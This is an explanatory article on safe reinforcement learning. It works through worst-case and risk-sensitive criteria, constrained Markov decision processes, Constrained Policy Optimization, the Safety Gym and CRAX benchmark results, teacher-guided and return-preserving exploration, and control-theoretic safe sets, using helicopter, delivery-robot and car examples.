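# Safe reinforcement learning and the control-theory meaning of AI safety

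## What "safe" means in reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning about agents that learn by trial and error when some errors would do too much damage, such as wrecking a robot or blowing up a chemical plant. It developed in operations research, robotics and control engineering (the discipline of keeping physical systems near a desired state), where researchers were writing about "unsafe" exploration by 1993. Some used "safe" to mean that an agent's results should not vary too much or fall too low, while others meant that certain events, such as a crash, should almost never happen, regardless of how much reward the agent earns otherwise.

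### Average reward and rare crashes

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. For example, a small robot helicopter learning to hover reads its position, speed and tilt (its *state*) many times a second and sets its controls (its *action*). Physics and the wind then produce the next state. The reward might be a few points for each moment near the target position and a large penalty for hitting the ground.

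The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so it makes no difference how the helicopter got where it is. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy yields a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the *return* is their sum:

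R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because the wind is random, the same policy produces a different return on each flight. The goal in ordinary RL is to find the policy with the highest average return, E[R].

Suppose a cautious policy for flying a helicopter scores 100 on every flight. An aggressive policy scores 120 on 99 flights out of 100 and crashes on the other, scoring −500. Its average is 0.99 × 120 − 0.01 × 500 = 113.8. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore learn to fly aggressively and crash about once every hundred flights, which is the correct solution to the problem as posed. A crash penalty above 1,880 would make the cautious policy score better on average, but we can calculate that figure only because the example gives the crash rates. In a real problem, nobody knows in advance what crash rate a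 given penalty will produce.

Learning adds another difficulty because the agent has to try actions to find out which ones work. A common scheme, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Random control inputs can easily crash a helicopter during training, even if the final policy would have flown it well.

### A definition with two "and/or"s

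García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to cover all of this with one definition. They define safe RL as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both.

Each "and/or" can be read three ways, so the sentence covers nine goals. A helicopter whose scores never drop below a tolerable figure achieves reasonable performance even if it occasionally hits something, while one that never touches anything but hovers badly satisfies only the constraints. The second "and/or" probably matters more in practice. If only deployment counts, an agent may crash ten thousand times in training, which is fine in a simulator but ruinous with real aircraft. The organisers of the helicopter-hovering event at the 2009 RL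 Competition scored entries only on performance after the learning phase. The winning team still started from neural networks that copied crash-free teacher policies, and García and Fernández count its approach as safe RL partly because that starting point reduces crashes during learning.

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already used almost the same phrase about performance and constraints, but ended it with "at all times". García and Fernández's looser ending in 2015 fits the literature they surveyed, since, as they observe, most methods that change the agent's objective aim for a safe final policy and do not try to make the learning safe. More recently, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, have returned to a stricter form, in which the agent must satisfy its constraints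 during both training and deployment.

García and Fernández sort the methods into two branches.

| Branch | Sub-branch | What the designer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation criterion | Worst case | Rank policies by their worst outcome |
| | Risk-sensitive | Charge each policy for its risk |
| | Constrained | Maximise return within set limits |
| | Other | Borrow measures from finance, such as value-at-risk |
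| Exploration process | External knowledge | Supply initial knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice |
| | Risk-directed exploration | Steer the choice of actions by a measure of risk |

The branches overlap. García and Fernández concede that an agent with a different objective will also explore differently, and they say the constrained criterion could have gone in either branch. Their classification is also in some tension with their definition, because a worst-case method does not maximise expected return. Taken literally, the definition would exclude much of the first branch.

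The case for the second branch is that an agent that starts with no knowledge can only discover that a state is disastrous by visiting it. García and Fernández therefore conclude that avoiding every disaster in a high-risk environment requires some outside knowledge. Risk-directed exploration has the same limitation. One such method keeps a running record of how erratic the agent's predictions have been for each action, and favours the more predictable actions. It worked on the helicopter task, but it could not protect the early flights because the record was not yet accurate.

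### Judging a policy by its worst case

Much of the first branch goes back to Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, who warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion and complained that most RL researchers had ignored the alternatives. The one he proposed was the minimax, or worst-case, criterion. In terms of reward, it asks for the policy

max over π of [ min over w of R(w) ],

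where w runs over every trajectory that can occur under π. The probability of a trajectory plays no part, provided it is possible at all.

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with two policies. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst-case return of 44 + 2γ, while policy μ returns 310 + 2γ on every run. The term 2γ is a reward of 2 that arrives one step later under both policies, so the discount factor doesn't affect the comparison. Choosing π over μ raises the expected return by 1 and lowers the worst-case return by 266.

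Most people would probably choose μ, but this example makes the worst-case criterion look better than it is. If μ had earned only 45 + 2γ, the criterion would still have selected it, even though it would have earned 266 less on average and only 1 more on the unluckiest run.

The same pessimism turns up in the learning algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and it nudges the estimate up or down with each new experience. Heger's version, Q̂-learning, uses the update

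Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The estimate can only fall. One freak gust lowers the value of an action for good, however well that action does on the next thousand flights. García and Fernández describe a 2003 test by Gaskett in a simulated world with a cliff and random slips, where the Q̂-learning agent became so pessimistic that it failed to reach its goal. Gaskett's own compromise, a weighted mix of the best and the worst next action, got there in some runs. Heger had suggested a softer criterion too, which ignores outcomes rarer than some chosen probability.

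A variant of the criterion deals with errors in the model. If the engineer is unsure how the helicopter responds to its controls, the agent can consider a set of plausible transition models and maximise the expected return under the least favourable one. The agent still averages over the wind and assumes the worst only about the model, which seems easier to accept.

### Putting a price on risk

Risk-sensitive criteria sit between the average and the worst case. They are older than RL: the founding paper is Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, published in 1972 in the operations research literature. In the notation used here, their criterion scores a policy by

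J(π) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)],

where β is a number that the designer chooses. The exponential gives low returns a disproportionate weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. The score is the policy's certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed return that an agent with this attitude to risk would accept in exchange for the gamble. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the approximation for small β:

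J(π) ≈ E[R] − (β/2) Var(R).

With this sign convention, positive β means risk-averse and negative β means risk-seeking. As β shrinks to zero, the criterion becomes the plain average, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the worst case. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández first define positive β as risk-averse but, a few lines later, write the formula so that negative β is risk-averse.

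Heger's two policies illustrate the effect of β if we assume that π's bad outcome happens once in a hundred runs and that its other runs all earn the same amount, which must then be about 313.7 + 2γ. The variance is about 720, so under the approximation the agent switches from π to μ once β exceeds 2/720, or about 0.0028. Under the exact formula, it switches at about 0.0023. The exact criterion is more cautious here because π has a rare large loss and many tiny gains, and variance does not distinguish between spread below the mean and spread above it.

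A plainer method, which comes from Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return. The main complaint against it, made by García and Fernández, is that variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones and can understate rare, severe losses. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10 cannot do worse than a certain return of 0, yet with β = 0.5 the gamble scores 5 − 0.25 × 25 = −1.25, so the agent rejects it. The exponential criterion values the same gamble at about 1.4. García and Fernández treat the exponential methods as also equating risk with variance, which seems a little unfair, because the exponential criterion depends on the whole shape of the distribution.

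Their stronger complaint was practical. In 2015, few methods could optimise the exponential criterion without the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. That gap has narrowed. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a model-free version of Q-learning for this criterion, with a proof that it converges to the optimal risk-averse values.

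### Safety as a requirement of its own

All of these criteria are based only on the return, so the protection they give depends on how well the return reflects the harm. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, thought that harm should not be measured through the return. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to count an explosion that might kill people as a loss of yield.

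They instead marked out a set Φ of error states and defined the risk of a policy, starting from state x, as the probability of ever entering one:

ρ(x) = P(some later state is in Φ, starting from x).

The probability of entering an error state can be completely unrelated to the spread of the return. A helicopter that crashes identically on every flight, for example, has no variance in its return. In their grid world, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the episode. The agent slips in an unintended direction on 21% of moves. Every policy therefore has the same worst case, so the worst-case criterion cannot distinguish between them. Variance doesn't identify the dangerous policies either, because a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals.

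Most people who used the word "safe" in learning control already had something similar in mind. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, by Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993), describes exploration with "unsafe, or even catastrophic" results, which it models as reaching failure states. Their simulated robot had to cross two rooms quickly without touching the walls. In one version, it learned only how to blend two existing controllers that both avoid obstacles. In the other, it chose its own raw accelerations, hit the walls more than 200 times, and needed over 20,000 trials to match what the first version achieved in 100. The second version's final route was 6% better, but the authors thought a slightly worse solution was acceptable in return for the added safety, which seems reasonable for a physical robot.

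Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* addressed the problem in the mid-1990s. His motivating example was an industrial production line, where a manager wants better performance but must avoid a breakdown while the system learns. He borrowed the idea of caution from dual control, the part of control theory that deals with acting on a system while still learning how it behaves. His program estimated the uncertainty in its model and, where data were sparse, planned over the whole range of possible next states. It therefore penalized unfamiliar actions for their chance of disaster. Schneider tested the program on moving a cart quickly while balancing a pole on it. Two controllers that treated their models as accurate failed from the full starting distance. The cautious controller never dropped the pole, and it reduced its penalty from 12,393 to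 6,270 over three trials. Schneider still counted a dropped pole as a very large penalty, so his method did not yet sharply separate safety inside the return from safety outside it.

In March 2002 AAAI, the American scientific society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium called "Safe Learning Agents". Perkins and Barto published their paper that December, and one form of safety in it has no connection to reward. The designer names a set of safe states, and a system that starts in the set must stay in it, either with certainty or with probability one, whatever the learning algorithm does.

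Geibel and Wysotzki set a weaker requirement. They thought it generally impossible to rule out error states, so they let the user choose a tolerable probability ω of entering one and sought the policy with the highest expected return whose risk stays below ω. The agent still has to learn the risk, and García and Fernández point out that it does so by visiting error states repeatedly, which for a helicopter means crashing. Still, stating the safety goal as a limit separate from the reward has become common. García and Fernández call this the constrained criterion in their 2015 survey, and Kushwaha and colleagues call it the prevalent formalism in the field today.

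## Constrained Markov decision processes and limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more *cost functions* added. A cost function assigns a number to each step, as a reward function does, but the number records harm: 1 for a collision, say, and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit, d, on the total cost that the agent may run up on average, and the problem becomes

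maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where R is the return and C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … is the total cost. If there are several cost functions, each has its own limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's cap on the probability of entering an error state is a special case, with no discounting and a cost of 1 on entering such a state, which ends the episode.

The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which deals with engineering controllers that have several goals at once, such as short delays and high throughput. The constraints need not concern physical danger. García and Fernández mention that New York State's tax department planned tax collection with a system that had legal, business and resource constraints.

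### A delivery robot with a collision limit

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 per trip and has a 0.10 chance of a collision. The slow one earns 6 and has a 0.02 chance. The operator sets a limit of 0.04 collisions per trip.

Always going fast exceeds the limit, and always going slow uses only half of it. If the robot goes fast on a fraction p of its trips, its collision rate is 0.10p + 0.02(1 − p), which reaches 0.04 at p = 0.25. The best policy is therefore to take the fast route on a random 25% of trips, for an average return of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state, but a CMDP may not. Kushwaha and colleagues associate this randomness with multiple constraints, although one constraint is enough here.

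The usual way to find such a policy is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a penalty λ for each collision and maximises E[R] − λE[C]. The fast route is then worth 10 − 0.10λ and the slow route 6 − 0.02λ. The two are equal at λ = 50, which is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the problem. It also measures how quickly the expected reward rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit by 0.01 would let the robot take the fast route on another 12.5% of trips, which would increase the average reward per trip by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

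A learning agent doesn't know the collision rates, so it has to find the price by trial. After each round of experience, it applies the update

λ ← max[0, λ + α(E[C] − d)],

where α is a step size and E[C] is estimated from the round. The price rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. With α = 100 and a starting price of zero, the robot goes fast, exceeds the limit by 0.06, and sees the price rise by 6. It goes fast for nine rounds in a row before the price reaches 54 and the slow route becomes the better choice. The price then falls by 2 a round. After three slow rounds it is down to 48, the robot goes fast once, and the price jumps back to 54. (At a price of exactly 50, the robot here goes slow.)

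From then on, the robot goes fast in one round out of four, so its long-run average is exactly right. But the policy in any given round is either always fast, which breaks the limit, or always slow. An engineer who stopped training and kept the latest policy would have a one-in-four chance of deploying the dangerous one. Neural-network policies change more gradually, but the same mechanism makes them swing too.

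This trial and error is unnecessary if the problem is small and the probabilities are known. Kushwaha and colleagues describe an alternative in which the unknowns are the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Expected return and expected cost are linear in these numbers, so a standard linear program finds the optimal policy directly.

A fixed penalty cannot make the robot choose the 25% mix. Any penalty below 50 makes it always go fast, and any penalty above 50 makes it always go slow. At exactly 50, every mixture of fast and slow scores 5, so the robot has no reason to prefer the 25% mix. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that, for a family of problems that includes CMDPs, no single reward function that stays the same over time can express the goal. The loss in this example is modest, since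 a robot with a penalty of 60 stays within the limit and earns 6 instead of 7. As with the helicopter's crash penalty, the bigger problem is finding the right penalty in advance.

### What the limit still allows

Over 1,000 trips, the optimal robot makes about 250 fast trips, with 25 expected collisions, and 750 slow trips, with 15. It counts as safe in the CMDP sense despite these 40 expected collisions.

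An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A second robot that collides on fewer trips, but hits four things whenever it does, could have the same average number of collisions per trip as the first.

| Measure | One collision on 4% of trips | Four collisions on 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions per trip | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance of any collision | 4% | 1% |
| Average collisions on the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 4 |

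An expected-cost limit treats the two robots as equally safe. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) lists alternatives that would distinguish them. A *chance constraint* caps the probability that total cost reaches some level. A 2% cap on the probability of any collision would accept only the second robot. A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) caps the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, as in the last row of the table, and could accept only the first robot. Which constraint is preferable depends on whether the operator worries more about frequent accidents or large ones.

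The period that a constraint covers matters as much as its type. On a single trip with at most one collision, the expected number of collisions equals the chance of a collision. Over a day of 20 independent trips, the 25% policy has a 56% chance of at least one collision, and even the slow route has a 33% chance. A 4% cap on the daily chance of a collision would rule out both routes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. An engineer can therefore enforce a chance constraint by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, though this is somewhat more cautious than the chance constraint requires.

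*State-by-state constraints* apply the limit separately in each situation. Suppose half of the robot's trips carry urgent parcels, for which the fast route earns 20. Under the ordinary limit, the robot earns the most by going fast on half of the urgent trips and none of the others. It earns 9.5 on average, but its collision rate is 0.06 on urgent trips and 0.02 on the rest. If the limit of 0.04 applied to each kind of trip, the robot would go fast on 25% of each and earn 8.25 on average. People who live near the customers with urgent parcels might well think the lower collision rate there was worth the loss of 1.25.

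The urgent parcels also show how a constrained problem can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most RL algorithms depend. Under this principle, the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. But a robot that reapplied the 0.04 limit on the morning of an urgent delivery would abandon its original plan. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a problem with a limit on expected frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that violates the principle, while a limit on each individual run avoids this.

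The strictest constraints in Wachi and colleagues' survey must hold at every step with probability one. Neither of the robot's routes would meet such a constraint, so the robot would have to stay in the depot. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce such constraints outside the learning algorithm, with safety filters that block unsafe actions.

Most research nonetheless uses the expected total cost, largely for convenience. As Wachi and colleagues explain, expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the agent can use ordinary RL on a weighted sum of the two. Chance constraints over a whole run are much harder to handle directly.

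García and Fernández raised three objections to constrained methods in 2015. First, the threshold is hard to choose and may be too permissive or too restrictive. The delivery robot's multiplier does not help with this choice, because it is 50 for any limit between 0.02 and 0.10. Below 0.02, no policy is feasible. Second, a constraint does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. This seems right, and the nine fast rounds at the start of the robot's training are an example. Third, many of these methods constrain the return or its variance, which is a poor measure of danger in most risky domains. This objection applies less to a CMDP with its own cost function.

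### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to deal with the short-term problem by keeping every policy near the limit during training, including policies represented by neural networks with thousands of parameters. Their algorithm, CPO, predicts the effect of a change to the policy before making it. It works with *advantages*, which measure how much more reward or cost an action leads to than the current policy's average in the same state. At each update, it looks for the new policy π that solves

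maximise E[A_R(s, a)]
subject to E[C under the current policy] + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
and D(π, current policy) ≤ δ.

Here A_R and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost, s is drawn from states that the current policy visited, and a is drawn from the new policy. D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The last condition defines a *trust region*, which limits CPO to small policy changes because the predictions are only accurate for those.

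CPO solves a simplified version of this problem and computes the multiplier from scratch at each update, whereas the Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from the previous update. If the policy is so far over the limit that no small step can bring it back, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after an exact update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

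where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, in any state. This guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the number multiplying ε is about 1,400, though ε itself should be small when the policy barely changes. They also derived an update that never exceeds the limit if it starts from a compliant policy, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use.

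They tested CPO on simulated robots. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and mostly kept it there, while a Lagrangian method often exceeded the limit or learned overly cautious policies. Starting the Lagrangian method with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simple point-shaped robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its return.

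In the comparison with fixed penalties, a four-legged robot trained to run in a circle ignored the safe region and incurred very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A value in between may work, but an engineer would have to find it by repeated training, during which the robot would behave unsafely.

### Safety Gym and the price of compliance

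Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, used this kind of result to argue that constrained RL should be the standard framework for safe exploration. Their main point was that a designer cannot work out which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. They added that even the right penalty for the final policy does nothing to keep the agent within its limits during training. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, illustrates the first point with a self-driving car. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for a collision until the car meets that rate.

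They also thought that constraints suit safety because there is usually a point beyond which less cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a temperature or a speed limit. It is less convincing for collisions, since a delivery robot that has 20 is clearly safer than one that has 40. An agent in a CMDP has no incentive to go below its limit, and it will use up the whole allowance whenever doing so earns more reward. The argument about training is also weaker than it looks, because the Lagrangian method breaks the limit while it searches for the price. Their first argument seems much the strongest. (Some alignment researchers object that someone still has to write the cost function correctly.)

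To measure progress, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach places, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter give 18 constrained environments, and the layout changes at random in every episode. The robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step in which it does something unsafe. They recorded the return, the cost per episode, and the average cost per step over the whole of training, which includes unsafe behavior that an algorithm has stopped by the end.

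The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could meet it and still act unsafely on 2.5% of its steps. Over the 10 million steps used to train the two simpler robots, that rate would produce 250,000 unsafe steps.

They trained each algorithm three times per environment, with different random seeds. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular RL algorithm that here ignored costs. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is an older, related algorithm, and the Lagrangian versions of both add an adjustable penalty for cost. The results below are averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1. "Violation" is how far the final cost exceeds the limit.

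| Algorithm | Violation | Return | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed about 97% of the excess cost but lost 76% of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also most of the excess cost. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, any agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, so CPO's high return matters little. They acknowledged that CPO's performance contradicted the 2017 result and blamed approximation errors in CPO on harder tasks. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that had helped CPO in 2017, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to CPO.

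Part of the 76% loss in return is unavoidable, because some of the return depends on cutting through hazards, which any compliant robot must avoid. The rest is lost because the algorithms learn badly under constraints. With the four-legged robot, plain PPO learned to walk and reach goals, while PPO-Lagrangian scored a return of 0.0. With the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian kept a return of 0.565 with almost no violation. Nobody knows the best return that a compliant policy could earn in these environments, so we can't tell from the table how large each loss is.

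### Benchmarks in 2026

Later work with far more computing power supports some of these findings. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds and again used a limit of 25. For each algorithm, the table gives the share of the 24 task settings in which the final policy met the limit, and the number in which it had the highest return among the algorithms that met the limit.

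| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Safe | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a price with a control-engineering rule | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost within a trust region | 83% | 6 |
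| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian still meets the limit most reliably and still earns little reward. P3O and FOCOPS earn more when they meet the limit, but they exceed it in a sizeable minority of settings. Subtracting costs from the reward worked half the time, which is consistent with the earlier criticisms of fixed penalties.

CRAX also supports the suspicion that poor tuning causes part of the loss in return when algorithms satisfy cost constraints. On one task, Tomilin and colleagues changed one PPO setting unrelated to safety, the cap on how far each update can move the policy. The returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. Rankings of safe RL algorithms may therefore partly reflect how well researchers tuned the underlying RL algorithm.

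Their analysis of random seeds raises doubts about older results. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval on a score extended about 40% either side of the mean, compared with 22% for five seeds. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, but only because the first few runs happened to give similar scores. Safety Gym's averages over 18 environments are probably more reliable than this suggests, but its results for single environments deserve some caution.

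Algorithms do much worse when they have to learn from camera images. On five of the eight CRAX tasks, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy from images, not even unconstrained PPO. On the other three, the constrained algorithms got lower returns and met the limit less reliably.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) attributes the oscillation in the Lagrangian method to the multiplier falling as soon as the policy becomes safe, which lets the reward pull the policy back over the limit. Its algorithm adds a second multiplier that never falls, so the pressure towards safety remains if the policy drifts back. During training, whenever the agent's own cost estimates predict a violation, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action, looks for a nearby one with a lower predicted cost, and nudges the policy towards it.

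They tested this on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. One version of the algorithm had an average cost between 0 and 14.4 on every task, while a standard Lagrangian method averaged 195 on one task. CPO exceeded the limit on six tasks, but training was short, and Liu and colleagues say CPO may need longer to settle. The new method did not always earn the highest reward. On a button-pressing task, it earned 29.4, while an older Lagrangian variant earned 35.2 and also met the limit.

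Individual episodes can still have costs well above these much better averages. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the same version of the new algorithm had a mean cost of 13.0 per episode with a standard deviation of 18.5. Costs cannot be negative, so a standard deviation that large with a mean of 13 is possible only if some episodes had costs over 25.

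## Safe exploration and safety filters in robotics and control

The robots in Safety Gym learned which places were hazardous by spending thousands of steps in them. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real aircraft may be destroyed the first time it enters a hazardous state. Avoiding such states from the start requires outside knowledge, as García and Fernández argued in their 2015 survey, and research on safe exploration is largely about where that knowledge comes from. It can come from demonstrations, a teacher who takes over when necessary, or a model of the system.

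### Demonstrations and teachers

The simplest approach is to record a competent pilot and start the agent from a policy that imitates the recordings. According to the survey, the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the agent can perform, and once the agent tries to improve on them, it reaches states that no demonstration covers. A teacher who stays available during training can help in those states, but the agent needs a rule for when to ask. In 1997 Clouse had an agent ask whenever its estimated values for the available actions were nearly equal. This works badly in a maze, where a wrong turn adds only a few steps, so the values are nearly equal almost everywhere.

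*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) introduced PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), an algorithm in which the agent relies on a teacher in unfamiliar states. The algorithm stores state-action pairs and counts a new state as known if it lies within a distance θ of a stored one. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus a little random noise. In an unknown state, it takes the teacher's action until it reaches a known state again. In the experiments, the teacher was a simple controller that was safe but far from optimal. The agent learns only from episodes that score within 5% of the best one so far, so that bad episodes don't make the policy worse.

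The standard deviation of the noise, σ, controls how much risk the agent takes. García and Fernández tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter, and running a company that could go bankrupt. In the parking task, the teacher drove the long way round an obstacle. With σ = 0.0009, the agent had no collisions in 500 attempts but barely improved on the teacher. With σ = 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned the highest reward, but it averaged 79 collisions per run over ten runs. With σ ten times larger still, it collided more and earned less.

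The trade-off between safety and performance was better for the helicopter. With moderate noise, it flew 5,000 episodes without a crash, and its average penalty per episode was about 36,000, compared with 78,000 for the teacher. More noise cut the penalty to about 15,000 but caused some crashes.

These results depended on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance to the car's steering, it hit the wall repeatedly even with σ = 0. In the 2015 survey, they also criticised their own all-or-nothing rule, because the teacher may be too late to save the agent once it is a distance θ from anything it knows. A later version follows the teacher with a probability that rises gradually with that distance.

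### Keeping a way back

Skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this habit into a definition of safety. An MDP is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other. Most exploration algorithms assumed this, although a crashed helicopter plainly violates it. Moldovan and Abbeel instead suppose that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

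P(the agent gets from its state at time T back to its home state) ≥ δ.

The probability of returning accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its model. Being certain that a way back exists is therefore not enough. If the way back is on the left in half of the plausible models and on the right in the other half, the agent may have only an even chance of choosing correctly.

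Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, based on the average model with a penalty for each uncertain transition. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for returning home from every state. It then solves a constrained MDP, in which the agent explores as much as possible while its estimated chance of getting home stays above δ.

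The simulated rover explored a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
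| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, those that accepted more risk learned more. Few mission planners would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover, but the true risk was probably lower because the stricter condition overstates it.

The criterion forbids good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A probe that cannot take off again has no δ-safe way to land on Mars, even if landing is the purpose of the mission. The operators could redefine the landing site as home, but then they have to decide in advance which irreversible steps are good, and the criterion doesn't help with that decision. The criterion can also be too lenient. A rover that crushes a scientific instrument and drives home satisfies it, unless the description of the home state includes the intact instrument. If the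 description includes everything, down to the charge in the battery, the rover can never return to that state.

### Stability and safe sets

Control engineers usually have at least a rough model of the system, and they defined good behaviour precisely long before they began using learning. An equilibrium, such as a helicopter hovering at its target, is *stable* if the system stays as close to it as required whenever it starts close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if the system also settles back to it after a small push. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) treats safety as stability. Its method improves a policy while using a statistical model of the system to certify that the policy remains stable.

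Stability alone does not rule out accidents. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, note that work on stability leaves out constraints on where the system may go. A controller that reliably brings a car to rest in its parking spot could still overshoot and hit the garage wall first. Roughly, stability means reaching a good state, while safety means never entering a bad one. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls safety the "dual" of stability.

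The central concept is *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if no trajectory that starts in the set ever leaves it. A *safe set* is a set that contains no failure states and that some available controller can make forward invariant. Perkins and Barto used this form of safety in 2002.

Consider a car at distance x from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate b. It needs v²/(2b) to stop, so its safe set consists of the states where

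h(x, v) = x − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

With b = 5 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop. If it is 5 m from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because no available control can prevent the crash.

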